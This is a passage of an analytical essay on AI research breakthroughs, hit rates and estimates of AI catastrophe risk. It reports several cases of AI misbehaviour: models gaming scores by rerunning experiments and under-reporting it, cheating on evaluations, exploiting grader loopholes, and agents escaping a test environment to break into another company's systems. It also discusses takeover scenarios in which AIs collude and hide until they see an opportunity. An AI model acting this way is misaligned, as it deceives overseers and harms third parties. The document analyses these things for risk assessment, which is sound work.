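3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. For the list −7, 1, 2, 5, 9 the answer is yes, because −7 + 2 + 5 = 0. The textbook method takes about n² steps for n numbers, so doubling the list quadruples the work. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every pair of places on a map, and textbook methods take about n³ steps for n places. After decades of trying, nobody had lowered either exponent. Many computer scientists came to assume that nobody could, and used that assumption to argue that dozens of other problems must be hard too.

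Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, showed that the assumption was false for both problems. Anthropic's Claude discovered the algorithm, and the two authors then simplified and strengthened it. Claude also checked the main results in Lean, which verifies proofs by computer. The exponent fell only from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. With a million numbers, the new exponent for 3SUM saves about 1 per cent of the steps, and saving half of them would require about 10³⁷⁶ numbers. These figures ignore the algorithm's constant factors, which the authors describe as enormous, so for now it has no practical use.

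The algorithm multiplies two large tables of numbers when only some entries of the answer matter. Fast multiplication methods repeatedly split the work into smaller multiplications and compute every entry, including those that aren't needed. The new algorithm follows a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, but skips each branch that doesn't affect a needed entry. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other formulas and failed. Other researchers had already proved that a fast way to do this task would lead to faster methods for 3SUM and shortest paths, and had taken those proofs as a sign that the task was hard. Now that an algorithm exists, the same proofs can be used to turn it into faster methods for those problems.

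The main ingredients were more than forty years old and the authors knew them well, so in Kruel's terms this was probably an improvement within known bounds rather than the discovery of an unknown unknown. It still overturned an assumption that much of a field relied on.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams wrote that their technique did not appear to work on satisfiability problems such as 3-SAT. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT, was disproved by other means the same month. According to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*, models at OpenAI and Anthropic produced almost identical disproofs on the same day, 16 October. Russell Impagliazzo, who helped propose the hypothesis, said the timing was a complete shock.

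That coincidence counts against Kruel's view that genuine novelty depends on dumb luck, because two systems are unlikely to make the same lucky discovery on the same day. The two efforts were not fully independent, though. Both models had presumably learned from much the same literature, and the 3SUM result eleven days earlier may have encouraged both companies to try.

In July 2026, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture is about functions that move points using polynomials. For example, the function that sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²) shifts points upwards, and subtracting x² puts them back. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a function stretches or squashes the space around each point. The conjecture held that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial function can always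 undo the move. SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* recounts the many failed proofs and notes that the counterexample leaves the two-dimensional version open.

The formula was short enough for a social media post, and anyone with algebra software can check it. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* quotes the mathematician Andrew Blumberg, who was not very surprised. He pointed out that checking a great many polynomials is hard for people but not for machines.

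Experts are sometimes right that a method does not exist. Most of them also suspected that there was no shortcut for computing the permanent, and the proofs of VP ≠ VNP confirmed it. Not all of them believed the hypothesis about 3-SAT. Ryan Williams of MIT had publicly doubted it for years, and he told AFP that he felt vindicated (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard, 2026).

### The search for a joke phrase

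In the next case, people knew an answer existed but looked for it in the wrong place. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that now help secure much of the web. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied a number, called a seed, for each curve. The cryptographer Valsorda explains that the procedure put each seed through a hash function, which scrambles its input in a way that is very hard to reverse, and used the output to set some of the curve's parameters. The NSA never said where the seeds came from, and some people suspected it had chosen them to create a secret weakness.

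Schneier, in *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds*, passed on a rumour that the seeds were hashes of English sentences. Jerry Solinas, the NSA employee who picked them, had told a story about a joke phrase but died in 2023 without leaving a record of the phrase. Valsorda organised a prize for finding the original sentences.

Anyone who accepted the rumour had an excellent test, but no phrase would ever have passed it, because the seeds did not come from phrases. The test was to hash a phrase and compare the result with a seed, which could be done millions of times a second.

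In October 2026 an Anthropic employee asked an internal Claude model, without hints, to find out how the seeds had been made. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026), the model set the joke phrase aside and guessed that the original program had used an ordinary random number generator of the 1990s. It compared 34 possible arrangements of such generators with the published seeds and found a pattern of zeros typical of one of them. The chance of that pattern arising by accident was 1 in 5,810. The model then ran the generator backwards and recovered ten of its starting values, which were computer clock readings dated between May 1997 and April 1998. The search took less than half an hour.

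Faster computers would not have helped anyone who was still hashing phrases. The model succeeded by choosing a better search space, though it could not explain the seed of another curve, B-163. Choosing search spaces well is one of the main things a superintelligence would need to do. The case also shows that a long record of human failure can be weak evidence of how hard something is to find. But an answer had to exist here, because somebody had produced the seeds, whereas nobody can be sure that a room-temperature superconductor is possible.

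### A training method that the models missed

AI systems also fail to find things that certainly exist. The research group Epoch AI tested this with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method people had recently invented for training language models, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The group asked two models that had never seen the method to invent one of their own, and measured how much of the human method's improvement each model could match.

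Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report that each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, but it also slowed training. Epoch put the figure at 15 per cent after adjusting for the slowdown, and even this gain seemed to come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

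Carrying out the idea was also difficult. Epoch tried newer models that appeared to have memorised the human method from their training data. GPT-6 Astra did best, using a partial version of the method, but fell short of the original result. Fable 5.1 started to implement the method but gave up after several experiments went badly. Fable 5 could not match the result even when Epoch gave it the text of the human paper. Knowing that a target exists, and roughly what it looks like, may therefore not be enough to reach it.

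Kirgis and colleagues had found something similar in July 2026, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an AI agent, with six days and a budget of $3,000. The researchers who had written the unpublished papers then reviewed the agents' papers, scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, and rejected both, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. The agents could read the literature and run hundreds of experiments, but they were bad at judging which hypothesis was worth a week of work and when to abandon one. Neither spent half of its budget.

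Two papers are a very small sample, and the people judging them were not neutral, because they had written their own papers on the same questions. But the agents' own reviewing tools had raised many of the same objections, and the agents largely failed to fix the problems.

### Successes per attempt

These cases don't show how often AI succeeds, because people picked each one for a reason. Measuring that requires a list of problems chosen in advance.

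Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, gave 67 problems to Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. It matched the best known answer in most cases and improved on it in several. They also described problems on which it did worse. In an earlier trial on more than 50 problems, DeepMind had reported improvements in about 20 per cent. Both lists were weighted towards problems that suited AlphaEvolve, because it needs a program that can score each attempt.

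The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of questions, and a website tracks which are still open. In December 2025 a DeepMind team set Aletheia, a research agent based on its Gemini models, to work on 700 of them. Aletheia proposed answers to 212, and experts could clearly grade 200 of those. They found serious errors in 137, and another 50 were correct only as answers to a misreading of the question. The remaining 13 correctly answered the intended question, but solutions to 8 of those problems had already been published.

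OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 was much larger. The company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that 127 of the solved problems came with computer-checked proofs.

| Search | Problems tried | What counts as a success | Successes | Hit rate |
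|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia, 2025 | 700 | An answer to the intended question | 13 | 1.9% |
| Aletheia, 2025 | 700 | An answer that seemed to be new | 5 | 0.7% |
| OpenAI's model, 2026 | About 4,000 | A published group of results | 372 | 9.3% |
| OpenAI's model, 2026 | About 4,000 | A solution released with a computer-checked proof | 127 | 3.2% |

The comparison is rough, because the lists contain different problems. OpenAI's 372 groups include significant progress as well as full solutions, so 9.3 per cent looks too high. But IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says that the company published only what it judged significant enough, so the model may have solved other problems that nobody counted. OpenAI has not said which problems the model failed to solve, though these would show what sort of target is out of its reach.

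*New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi, 2026) reports that the release dealt with 90 of the 500 problems on one list of the most important in mathematics. The hit rate on the most famous problems, 18 per cent, was not especially low, so fame evidently isn't a good measure of how hard a problem is for this model.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 per cent of everyday research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. They did much better at monitoring training runs (79 per cent) than at launching them (35 per cent) or at writing the code that serves finished models (25 per cent). TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) adds rates of 69 per cent for communication, 58 per cent for analysis and 43 per cent for building research infrastructure. All of these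 rates are far higher than those for open problems, as one would expect, since a competent person could do most of the tasks.

### Why headlines overstate the hit rate

The simplest reason is that headlines seldom include the number of attempts. OpenAI's release could accurately be headlined "AI solves hundreds of open problems" or "AI fails to produce a publishable result on nine problems out of ten". The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem* mentions that another DeepMind system solved nine Erdős problems, but not how many it tried. Success on nine out of ten would be astonishing, while nine out of 700 would be about as good as Aletheia's result.

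Some reported successes turn out to be smaller than first claimed. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that GPT-5 had found solutions other people had already published. He had listed the problems as open only because he did not know of those papers. Finding them was useful, but it was a different achievement from solving open problems.

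A system can also make a method look better than it is by repeating a run and keeping the best result. Both models in Epoch's test did this with nearly identical training runs. If a method does nothing and chance varies its score with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 runs will be about 1.9 points above the true score on average, and it will look like an improvement. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and its write-up mentioned them only in passing. A reader who trusted the write-ups would have counted two successes, but Epoch found hardly any.

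Even careful evaluators may get very different figures from the same attempts. METR, which tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that Sol cheated so often that METR could not settle on a number. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted attempts in which Sol cheated as failures, 71 if it excluded them, and over 270 if it counted them as successes.

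Mathematicians have asked for information that would make hit rates easier to judge. An advisory group urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind each result, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI left out the prompts and the computing time for each problem, though OpenAI did give an average of roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

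### Why a hit rate is a poor ceiling

That average matters because OpenAI was not trying very hard. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* says that nearly every result came from a single agent answering a single prompt. In September, OpenAI's model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids. For that problem, the company used a large swarm of agents and reportedly spent millions of dollars on computing. If it spent as much on each of the problems the model failed to solve in October, the model would probably solve more of them. A superintelligence with a strong interest in one target would also keep working on it for more than three hours.

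The systems are also improving quickly. OpenAI's agents completed 23 per cent of the two-to-four-hour tasks in March and twice that share in October. Some of that rise may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks to hand over, as OpenAI's report acknowledges and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) points out. But other measures have risen too. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) recall in *We tried to automate Epoch* that AI failed every task when a colleague first tried to automate his own job. In October 2026, the best models averaged 65 per cent on a larger set of Epoch's regular tasks.

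Timothy Gowers, one of the experts Kruel sent his questions to in 2011, told Sky News that within a year AI had gone from the level of a mediocre doctoral student in mathematics to that of a top researcher, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

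A failure can quickly go out of date. OpenAI's October release contained only a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, but an AI-assisted proof of the full hypothesis followed in November.

Rapid progress does not make every target reachable. A system that looks for a fast exact method for permanents will have a hit rate of zero however much it improves, because there is no such method. The 9.3 per cent figure is an average over thousands of mathematical problems, so it is neither an estimate of, nor an upper limit on, the chance that a much more capable system could design a molecular assembler.

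### Quick checks and slow experiments

Most of the striking successes are in mathematics and computer science, where a system can quickly check whether it has succeeded. Lean accepts or rejects a proof, so a model can try thousands of arguments and keep one that works. Three of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts had been withdrawn by the time Zvi wrote, and none of the three had a Lean proof.

Checks on programs are nearly as quick but less certain. A program can answer a hundred test questions correctly and still get the next one wrong, and a system can aim at the test instead of the task. AlphaEvolve often found loopholes in the programs that scored its answers. In security tests during 2026, agents also took routes their developers had not foreseen. In July, some of OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to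 ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026).

Drug researchers have no equivalent of Lean. In 2025 James Collins's group at MIT used AI to design more than 36 million possible antibiotics. For one of its two approaches, the group picked 80 compounds to have made, but suppliers could produce only 2. In total the group tested 24 compounds, fewer than one for every million designed. Seven worked against bacteria, and two of those also treated infections in mice. That is a very good hit rate for new antibiotics, but it covers only the compounds that somebody could make and test.

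Testing a drug in people takes longer still. The company Insilico Medicine took about 18 months to choose a protein to attack in a serious lung disease and design a drug, rentosertib, to attack it, using AI for both. Several years later, in June 2025, the company and its collaborators published a trial with 71 patients. After twelve weeks, the 18 patients on the most effective dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 less. The result is encouraging, but the groups were small and the trial's main purpose was to test safety. A better designer could improve the drug, but measuring its effect on patients' lungs would still take twelve weeks.

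Materials fall in between, because a laboratory can often make and measure one within days or weeks. In January 2025 Microsoft described MatterGen, a model that designs crystals with chosen properties. The researchers asked for a material with a resistance to compression of 200 gigapascals, and a laboratory made one of the designs and measured 169. Two of SuperC's candidates were made, and both were new superconductors. These are successes, but one or two samples give a very uncertain hit rate, and both teams chose the candidates they thought most promising.

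After the October release, the economist Kevin Bryan wrote that if he ran strategy at an AI company, his first priority would be to do the same for medicine and batteries as fast as possible. Better models will help, since they can suggest candidates that are easier to make or work out which experiment would settle a question soonest. But the 2026 results in mathematics are weak evidence about how quickly discoveries will come in fields where each check takes weeks and may give a misleading answer. For the same reason, they are better evidence about a plan that needs a new algorithm than about one that needs a new material.

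### Kruel's chess program and Fermat's Last Theorem

The self-taught chess program that Kruel asked about arrived in December 2017, when DeepMind presented AlphaZero. It learned by playing against itself, surpassed Stockfish after about four hours of training, and then won 28 games and drew 72 in a 100-game match. Two years later, DeepMind's MuZero reached a similar level without being given the rules. Kruel's question is no longer a reason to doubt what AI can learn, and it was a weaker reason than it seemed even in 2011, because Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon had learned to play backgammon well by playing itself in the early 1990s.

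Kruel's other marker was Fermat's Last Theorem, which took almost four centuries to prove. Neither a problem's age nor the length of its proof is now a good guide to what AI can do. Many of OpenAI's papers are more than a hundred pages long, according to Hindustan Times, and the model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, open for nearly ninety years, in 88 hours. How long a problem stays open depends on how many people have worked on it and what they knew, as well as on its difficulty.

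Kruel could reply that mathematicians spent much of those centuries inventing the concepts that Wiles needed, while OpenAI's model started with all of modern mathematics. This is a fair point, since the 2026 results do not show that an AI with only the mathematics of Fermat's time could have proved the theorem. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested training a model only on what people knew in 1911 to see whether it can come up with general relativity. That would test Kruel's doubts about the Babylonian mathematician much better than any number of solved problems.

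His concession that an AI could solve "some well-defined narrow problems" also covers more of the record than one might expect. People posed the 4,000 problems, asked where the seeds came from and stated the hypotheses that Claude and OpenAI's models refuted. In the terms Kruel borrowed from Rumsfeld, these were known unknowns. But problems from almost every area of mathematics no longer seem "narrow", and catastrophe scenarios often describe their targets in advance too.

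There is less evidence about whether AI can come up with the questions and ideas itself. OpenAI asked its researchers where the central ideas behind its recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, researchers on the main stage of training credited every central idea to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited all the ideas they named to people. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead for long.

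## How unknown options should count in an estimate of danger

People chose the problems that AI systems tried to solve in 2025 and 2026, but a superintelligence that wanted power could choose its own. If it failed to design a molecular assembler, it could try something else, and only one of its attempts would have to work.

Kruel's opponents were already using this reply when he wrote. In *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* he quotes a draft by Luke Muehlhauser of the Singularity Institute. Muehlhauser thought an intelligence explosion might be fairly probable because, like the evolution of eyes, it could "come about through many different paths", and he added that people tend to underestimate the chance of such events.

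### Ten routes to one disaster

Suppose a system has ten possible routes to a catastrophe, each with a 10 per cent chance of working, and the routes succeed or fail independently. The chance that all ten fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, so the chance that at least one works is about 65 per cent. A sceptic who correctly judges each route unlikely to work would therefore be mistaken to conclude that all ten will probably fail.

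Kruel thought the case for danger had the opposite structure. In *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* he wrote the probability of explosive self-improvement, which LessWrong readers called FOOM, as

P(FOOM) = P(P1 ∧ P2 ∧ P3 ∧ P4 ∧ P5)

where ∧ means "and". The five premises are that fast self-improvement is logically possible, that it is physically possible, that it is economically feasible, that it happens by default when somebody builds a general AI, and that people will develop such an AI quickly. If the premises were independent and each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only 33 per cent.

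The premises are not independent, as his readers pointed out. Whatever is economically feasible is also physically possible, and whatever is physically possible is logically possible. So if there is an 80 per cent chance that self-improvement is economically feasible, there is an 80 per cent chance that the first three premises are all true, whereas multiplying three 80 per cent chances gives 51 per cent. The other two premises are unnecessary, because an explosion could happen without being the default, or after very slow development.

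Another reader showed that this method can shrink a theory's probability merely by dividing its premises. If nobody should be more than 99 per cent sure of any premise, a theory with two premises can be at most 98 per cent likely. Splitting each premise into three lowers the limit to 94 per cent, although nobody has learned anything. Kruel admitted that he had wrongly counted the same doubt more than once. The correct method multiplies the probability of the first premise by that of the second if the first is true, then by that of the third if the first two are true, and so on.

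Kruel's worry about shared assumptions still applies after this correction. Suppose that each of the ten routes works only if the AI can first improve itself explosively, and that the chance of this is 20 per cent. The chance that at least one route works then cannot exceed 20 per cent, however many routes there are. In the table, each route still has a 10 per cent chance overall. The routes that share the condition have a 50 per cent chance of working if it holds and no chance if it doesn't.

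| Routes | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|
| 10 independent | 65% |
| 20 independent | 88% |
| 10 that share the condition | Just under 20% |
| 20 that share the condition | Just under 20% |
| 5 independent and 5 that share the condition | 52% |

If ten routes to catastrophe each have a 10 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 65 per cent if they are independent, but it could be as low as 20 per cent if they tend to succeed or fail together. Adding one route that does not need an intelligence explosion strengthens the case for danger more than adding ten that do, because those ten all fail if no explosion happens.

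One commenter called the choice between "and" and "or" a false dichotomy, because logicians can rewrite any such claim in either form. In Kruel's example, Mary goes shopping if she has money, the shop is open, and she is hungry or thirsty. Equivalently, she goes if she has money, the shop is open and she is hungry, or if she has money, the shop is open and she is thirsty. The probability is the same either way. Anyone who distrusts long conjunctions should also distrust the sceptics' claim that "no route will work", since it can be rewritten as the claim that the first route fails and the second fails and so on.

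An estimate of danger should also include routes to catastrophe that nobody has named, which were the target of Kruel's jibe about magic. One of his readers complained that people had already suggested dozens of scenarios, and that critics would find fault with any scenario until it happened. A more sceptical reader replied that people crossing a road look both ways for cars but don't keep looking up for meteorites, though one could hit them. That comparison is fair for any single unlikely scenario, but many such scenarios could together be likely enough to justify precautions, just as looking up would be sensible if there were enough meteorites.

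An unnamed route to catastrophe should get some probability, and calling it magic is a poor reason to give it none. But it depends on the same conditions as the named routes. An AI would still have to make the discovery, turn it into something usable and act before anyone stopped it. If that takes an intelligence explosion, the 20 per cent limit applies to the unnamed routes too.

### Human-level AIs in large numbers

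Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, once took Kruel's side of this argument. In 2011, he objected that the Singularity Institute's work would be useful only if many questionable claims were all true. He later became much more worried about AI, but his argument in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* does not rely on superintelligence.

Karnofsky imagines an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, and no more. Developers would need far more computing power to train such a system than to run one copy of it. Using published estimates of both amounts, he calculates that a developer could use the computing power that trained the system to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over a thousand times as many workers as Google or Intel employs, and between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's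 working-age population. The copies could then earn money to pay for more copies.

He asks us to suppose that, for some reason, these AIs work together to overthrow humanity. He compares them to a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet, and he thinks we should worry about either.

Kruel's question does not apply to this argument. The copies would write software, trade, negotiate and plan, as people already do, so nobody has to explain how the copies would know what they could come up with. They might also do research, but they would not have to be better at it than human researchers.

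Some of Kruel's other objections do apply, such as that an AI's creators would notice a plan to take over the world. Karnofsky answers that companies would probably have put AIs to work throughout the economy by then. Hostile AIs could mostly behave well until they saw an opportunity, and they would look like AIs doing their jobs. He expects some warning signs, but points out that people in revolutions can start fighting very quickly when they see a chance of winning.

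The assumption that the AIs would work together is easier to question. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, suggests that billions of competent AI agents might instead stop any one system from taking over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people would not know how to keep any of those agents on their side. Kraus thinks that imperfect alignment (getting an AI to pursue the aims its developers intend) might be enough to prevent widespread collusion.

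Copies of one system would probably share whatever aims its training produced, so they might cooperate more easily than the same number of people would. But developers who found a dangerous aim in one copy would also have found it in all the others.

In October 2026, OpenAI's agents were not yet at the level Karnofsky describes, judging by their record on everyday research tasks, but they were improving quickly.

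Kraus also doubts that people would be as inattentive as they are in the book's story about Sable, an AI that can solve the Riemann hypothesis. Sable's developers do no real safety testing, and nobody suspects an AI when it attacks. Kraus was probably right about this, since governments and laboratories were already debating superintelligence by the time AI helped to prove the hypothesis in 2026. It is harder to say whether this attention would be enough to stop a system like Sable.

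Karnofsky's route therefore does not require an intelligence explosion, but it has shared conditions of its own. The AIs have to turn against people and cooperate with each other, and people have to fail to stop them in time. A numerical estimate of the danger has to include how likely these conditions are.

### Radical uncertainty

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) treats our ignorance of the future as a reason to worry less about any particular disaster. He argues that nobody foresaw what the printing press would bring, and that nobody can foresee the longer-term effects of AI. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as unlikely. He therefore considers human extinction a distant possibility, "just like every other future you might be trying to imagine".

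Cowen also explains why people who think about AI for a long time become pessimistic. He argues that destroying is easier than creating, so a story about destruction is short and easy to tell, while it is hard to describe how everything might hold together. This is a good reason not to trust a story just because it comes easily to mind. But if destruction is easier than creation, some of the pessimism makes sense.

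Cowen expects readers to ask whether he would board a plane if he had no idea whether it could land. He answers that nobody can stay on the ground, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway. This argument is about what to do, and it could be sound even if the danger were large. Cowen supports work on alignment and has funded some of it.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that it is a fallacy to argue that things will be fine because we have no idea what will happen. He imagines astronomers seeing an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth. We would have no idea what it would do, and it would be strange to find that reassuring.

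Alexander considers three ways to rescue Cowen's argument. The first is to use base rates. There have been about a hundred major inventions since agriculture, and none has killed everyone. But Alexander offers a competing base rate, claiming that a more intelligent species has succeeded an earlier one about a dozen times, as when *Homo erectus* followed *Homo habilis*, and wiped it out every time. Fossils suggest that those two species lived alongside each other for several hundred thousand years, so this base rate is doubtful. The second way is to count scenarios, so that if extinction is one possibility in a hundred, its chance is 1 per cent. But then the estimated danger from the starship would fall whenever someone thought of another harmless thing the aliens might want. The third is to assume that a danger has no chance of happening until somebody proves it. Alexander says that doctors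 did this when they told people there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between humans.

A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk*, a LessWrong post, observed that radical uncertainty about safety would make both optimists and pessimists more moderate. Cowen expects AI to do considerably more good than harm, so he should presumably become less sure of that.

One contributor to *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, another LessWrong discussion, reads Cowen more charitably. On this reading, his main point is that our civilisation depends on taking an optimistic view of Knightian uncertainty, meaning uncertainty that people cannot put probabilities on. Cowen would then be defending a general policy and would not need to forecast what AI will do.

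People can make the same mistake in the other direction, by arguing that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be terrible. The inference from unpredictability is a version of this, because it turns our failure to foresee what a system would discover into a prediction about what it would discover.

Alexander comes close to the mirror error himself. He ends by saying that you should give a statement a probability of 50 per cent if you are totally uncertain about it. Consider three statements about a superintelligence: people will die out, people will survive with machines in charge, and people will survive and stay in charge. If you are totally uncertain about each, the rule gives each 50 per cent, for a total of 150 per cent. But only one can be true, so the total cannot exceed 100 per cent. Alexander did not rely on the rule for his own estimate of the chance that AI causes human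 extinction, which was 33 per cent. He reached it by thinking about the question.

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of a more elaborate version of the mirror error. Evolution modifies proteins that already work. The ones we use to see red and green, for example, are about 96 per cent similar. Creationists overlook this when they argue, as they sometimes do, that evolution could never have found a working protein because almost all possible proteins do nothing. Gyges argues that the huge number of possible hostile minds is equally irrelevant, because developers start from human data and existing systems rather than picking a mind at random. Gyges makes the same objection to counting all the ways for things to go wrong.

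This is right about counting, but it does not show that the developers' search will end well, because they may be selecting for the wrong thing without realising it. The same reasoning applies to an AI's discoveries. Even if nearly all unknown discoveries are harmless, a system trying to find a harmful one would not be choosing at random.

### Why unknown cures might not cancel unknown weapons

Unknown discoveries include cures, better locks and ways to read an AI's goals, as well as weapons. If we know nothing else about them, we have no reason to expect more harm than benefit. Kruel gave an example in which the only evidence for global warming was somebody's essays. One of his readers made a similar point, that on this evidence people might just as well be emitting too little carbon dioxide. The reader doubted that the AI case was symmetrical in this way, but did not explain why.

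The system's goals could make the difference, since a system that wanted to help people would look for cures. The usual reason to expect it to look for weapons instead is instrumental convergence, the claim that AIs with very different goals would all seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne cite work by Gallow suggesting that some traditional versions of this argument may fail if we know nothing about the AI's goals. They also think an AI might want power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity, just as a state can seek power without destroying all its competitors.

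Attackers can often act faster than defenders. If an AI finds a flaw in widely used software, somebody can exploit it the same day, while the repair has to reach millions of machines. Defenders who find the flaw first can reverse this advantage by repairing it before anyone else knows about it.

Some harms are also irreversible, so good discoveries cannot make up for them afterwards. Suppose new discoveries bring a 1 per cent chance of extinction every year. Over a century, the chance of extinction is about 63 per cent, however many diseases people cure. But some good discoveries reduce the danger. If better defences halve the yearly risk every ten years, the total chance of extinction never reaches 20 per cent.

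People often say that an attacker needs only one opening while a defender has to close them all. If each of a hundred weak points has a 99 per cent chance of holding, there is again a 63 per cent chance that at least one fails. But a takeover would probably have several stages. Kraus points out that Sable has to get past one obstacle after another, and better precautions at many of them could have made its plan harder. If an AI had to get past five independent defences, each of which stopped 90 per cent of attempts, only one attempt in 100,000 would succeed. Real defences are unlikely to be independent, because a system that can fool one monitor can probably fool a similar one.

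### A number for "none of the above"

Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, give a probability to something nobody has thought of by adding one more outcome, x, to the outcomes a person already knows about. This outcome means "none of the above", and it may stand for one unknown outcome, many, or none.

Karni and Vierø give the example of a choice between two medicines. Each can succeed or fail, which makes four combinations. If each might also have an effect that nobody has imagined, called x, there are nine combinations, five of which include x. You can bet on x without knowing what it is, because you can tell afterwards whether something happened that was not on the list. Karni and Vierø use choices like this to work out how likely a person thinks x is. They also give x a value, which is lower for somebody who fears the unknown than for somebody who finds it exciting.

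Cowen and Yudkowsky might agree that AI will bring something nobody has imagined and still assign it very different values. The theory can describe that disagreement clearly but cannot settle it.

The catch-all, the share of probability kept for something nobody has thought of, can change as people learn. Suppose a doctor gives a medicine a 60 per cent chance of success and a 30 per cent chance of failure, and leaves 10 per cent for the catch-all. Researchers then discover an unexpected side effect. The doctor gives it 8 per cent and keeps 7 per cent for anything still unknown. Under a rule that Karni and Vierø call reverse Bayesianism, success should still be twice as likely as failure, so their probabilities fall to about 57 and 28 per cent.

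The catch-all shrank here, but a discovery can also make it grow. As explorers mapped the Earth, fewer regions were left to find. In contrast, discovering atoms and the structure of DNA answered some questions but also suggested that people had known less than they thought.

Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Beyond Uncertainty* that people can predict that they will become aware of new possibilities, even though they cannot predict which ones. In their simplified example, a conservationist in Australia is deciding whether to release a moth that may eat the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. The conservationist considers only whether the moth will eat the cactus, and overlooks the possibility that it will eat native plants and become a pest itself. In the 1920s the real moth did destroy the cactus, but other introduced species turned out badly. Someone who knew this history would expect surprises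 from the next release without being able to name them.

There is still some dispute about the theory. Steele and Stefánsson offer counterexamples to reverse Bayesianism, and some philosophers consider catch-alls defective. De Canson disagrees with them, arguing in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that orthodox probability theory is well suited to people who become aware of new possibilities.

Estimating the chance of a catastrophe from the chance of a surprise takes several more steps. Suppose you are 90 per cent sure that a superintelligence will discover something nobody has imagined. You still need the chance that one such discovery would let it overpower people, that it would find that one in time, and that it would use it. If these chances are 20, 50 and 30 per cent, each assuming the steps before it, the danger from unimagined discoveries is 2.7 per cent. If they are 80, 90 and 80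 per cent, the danger is 52 per cent, even though you are just as sure of a surprise.

A record of past surprises can help estimate some of these numbers. If engineers list the ways their machines might fail, and 20 out of 100 serious failures have causes that were not on the lists, then 20 per cent is a sensible catch-all for unlisted causes of serious failure in the next machine of the same kind. Like a Good–Turing estimate, this works only while the source of the surprises stays the same, and nobody has such a record for superintelligences.

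Keeping the catch-all for unknown options separate also makes an estimate easier to criticise. If somebody puts the danger at 60 per cent but can trace only 10 percentage points to scenarios they can describe, the other 50 come from unknown options. That might be reasonable, but a critic can ask what evidence supports the 50, which is more useful than dismissing the unknown options as magic.

### The forecaster and the safety engineer

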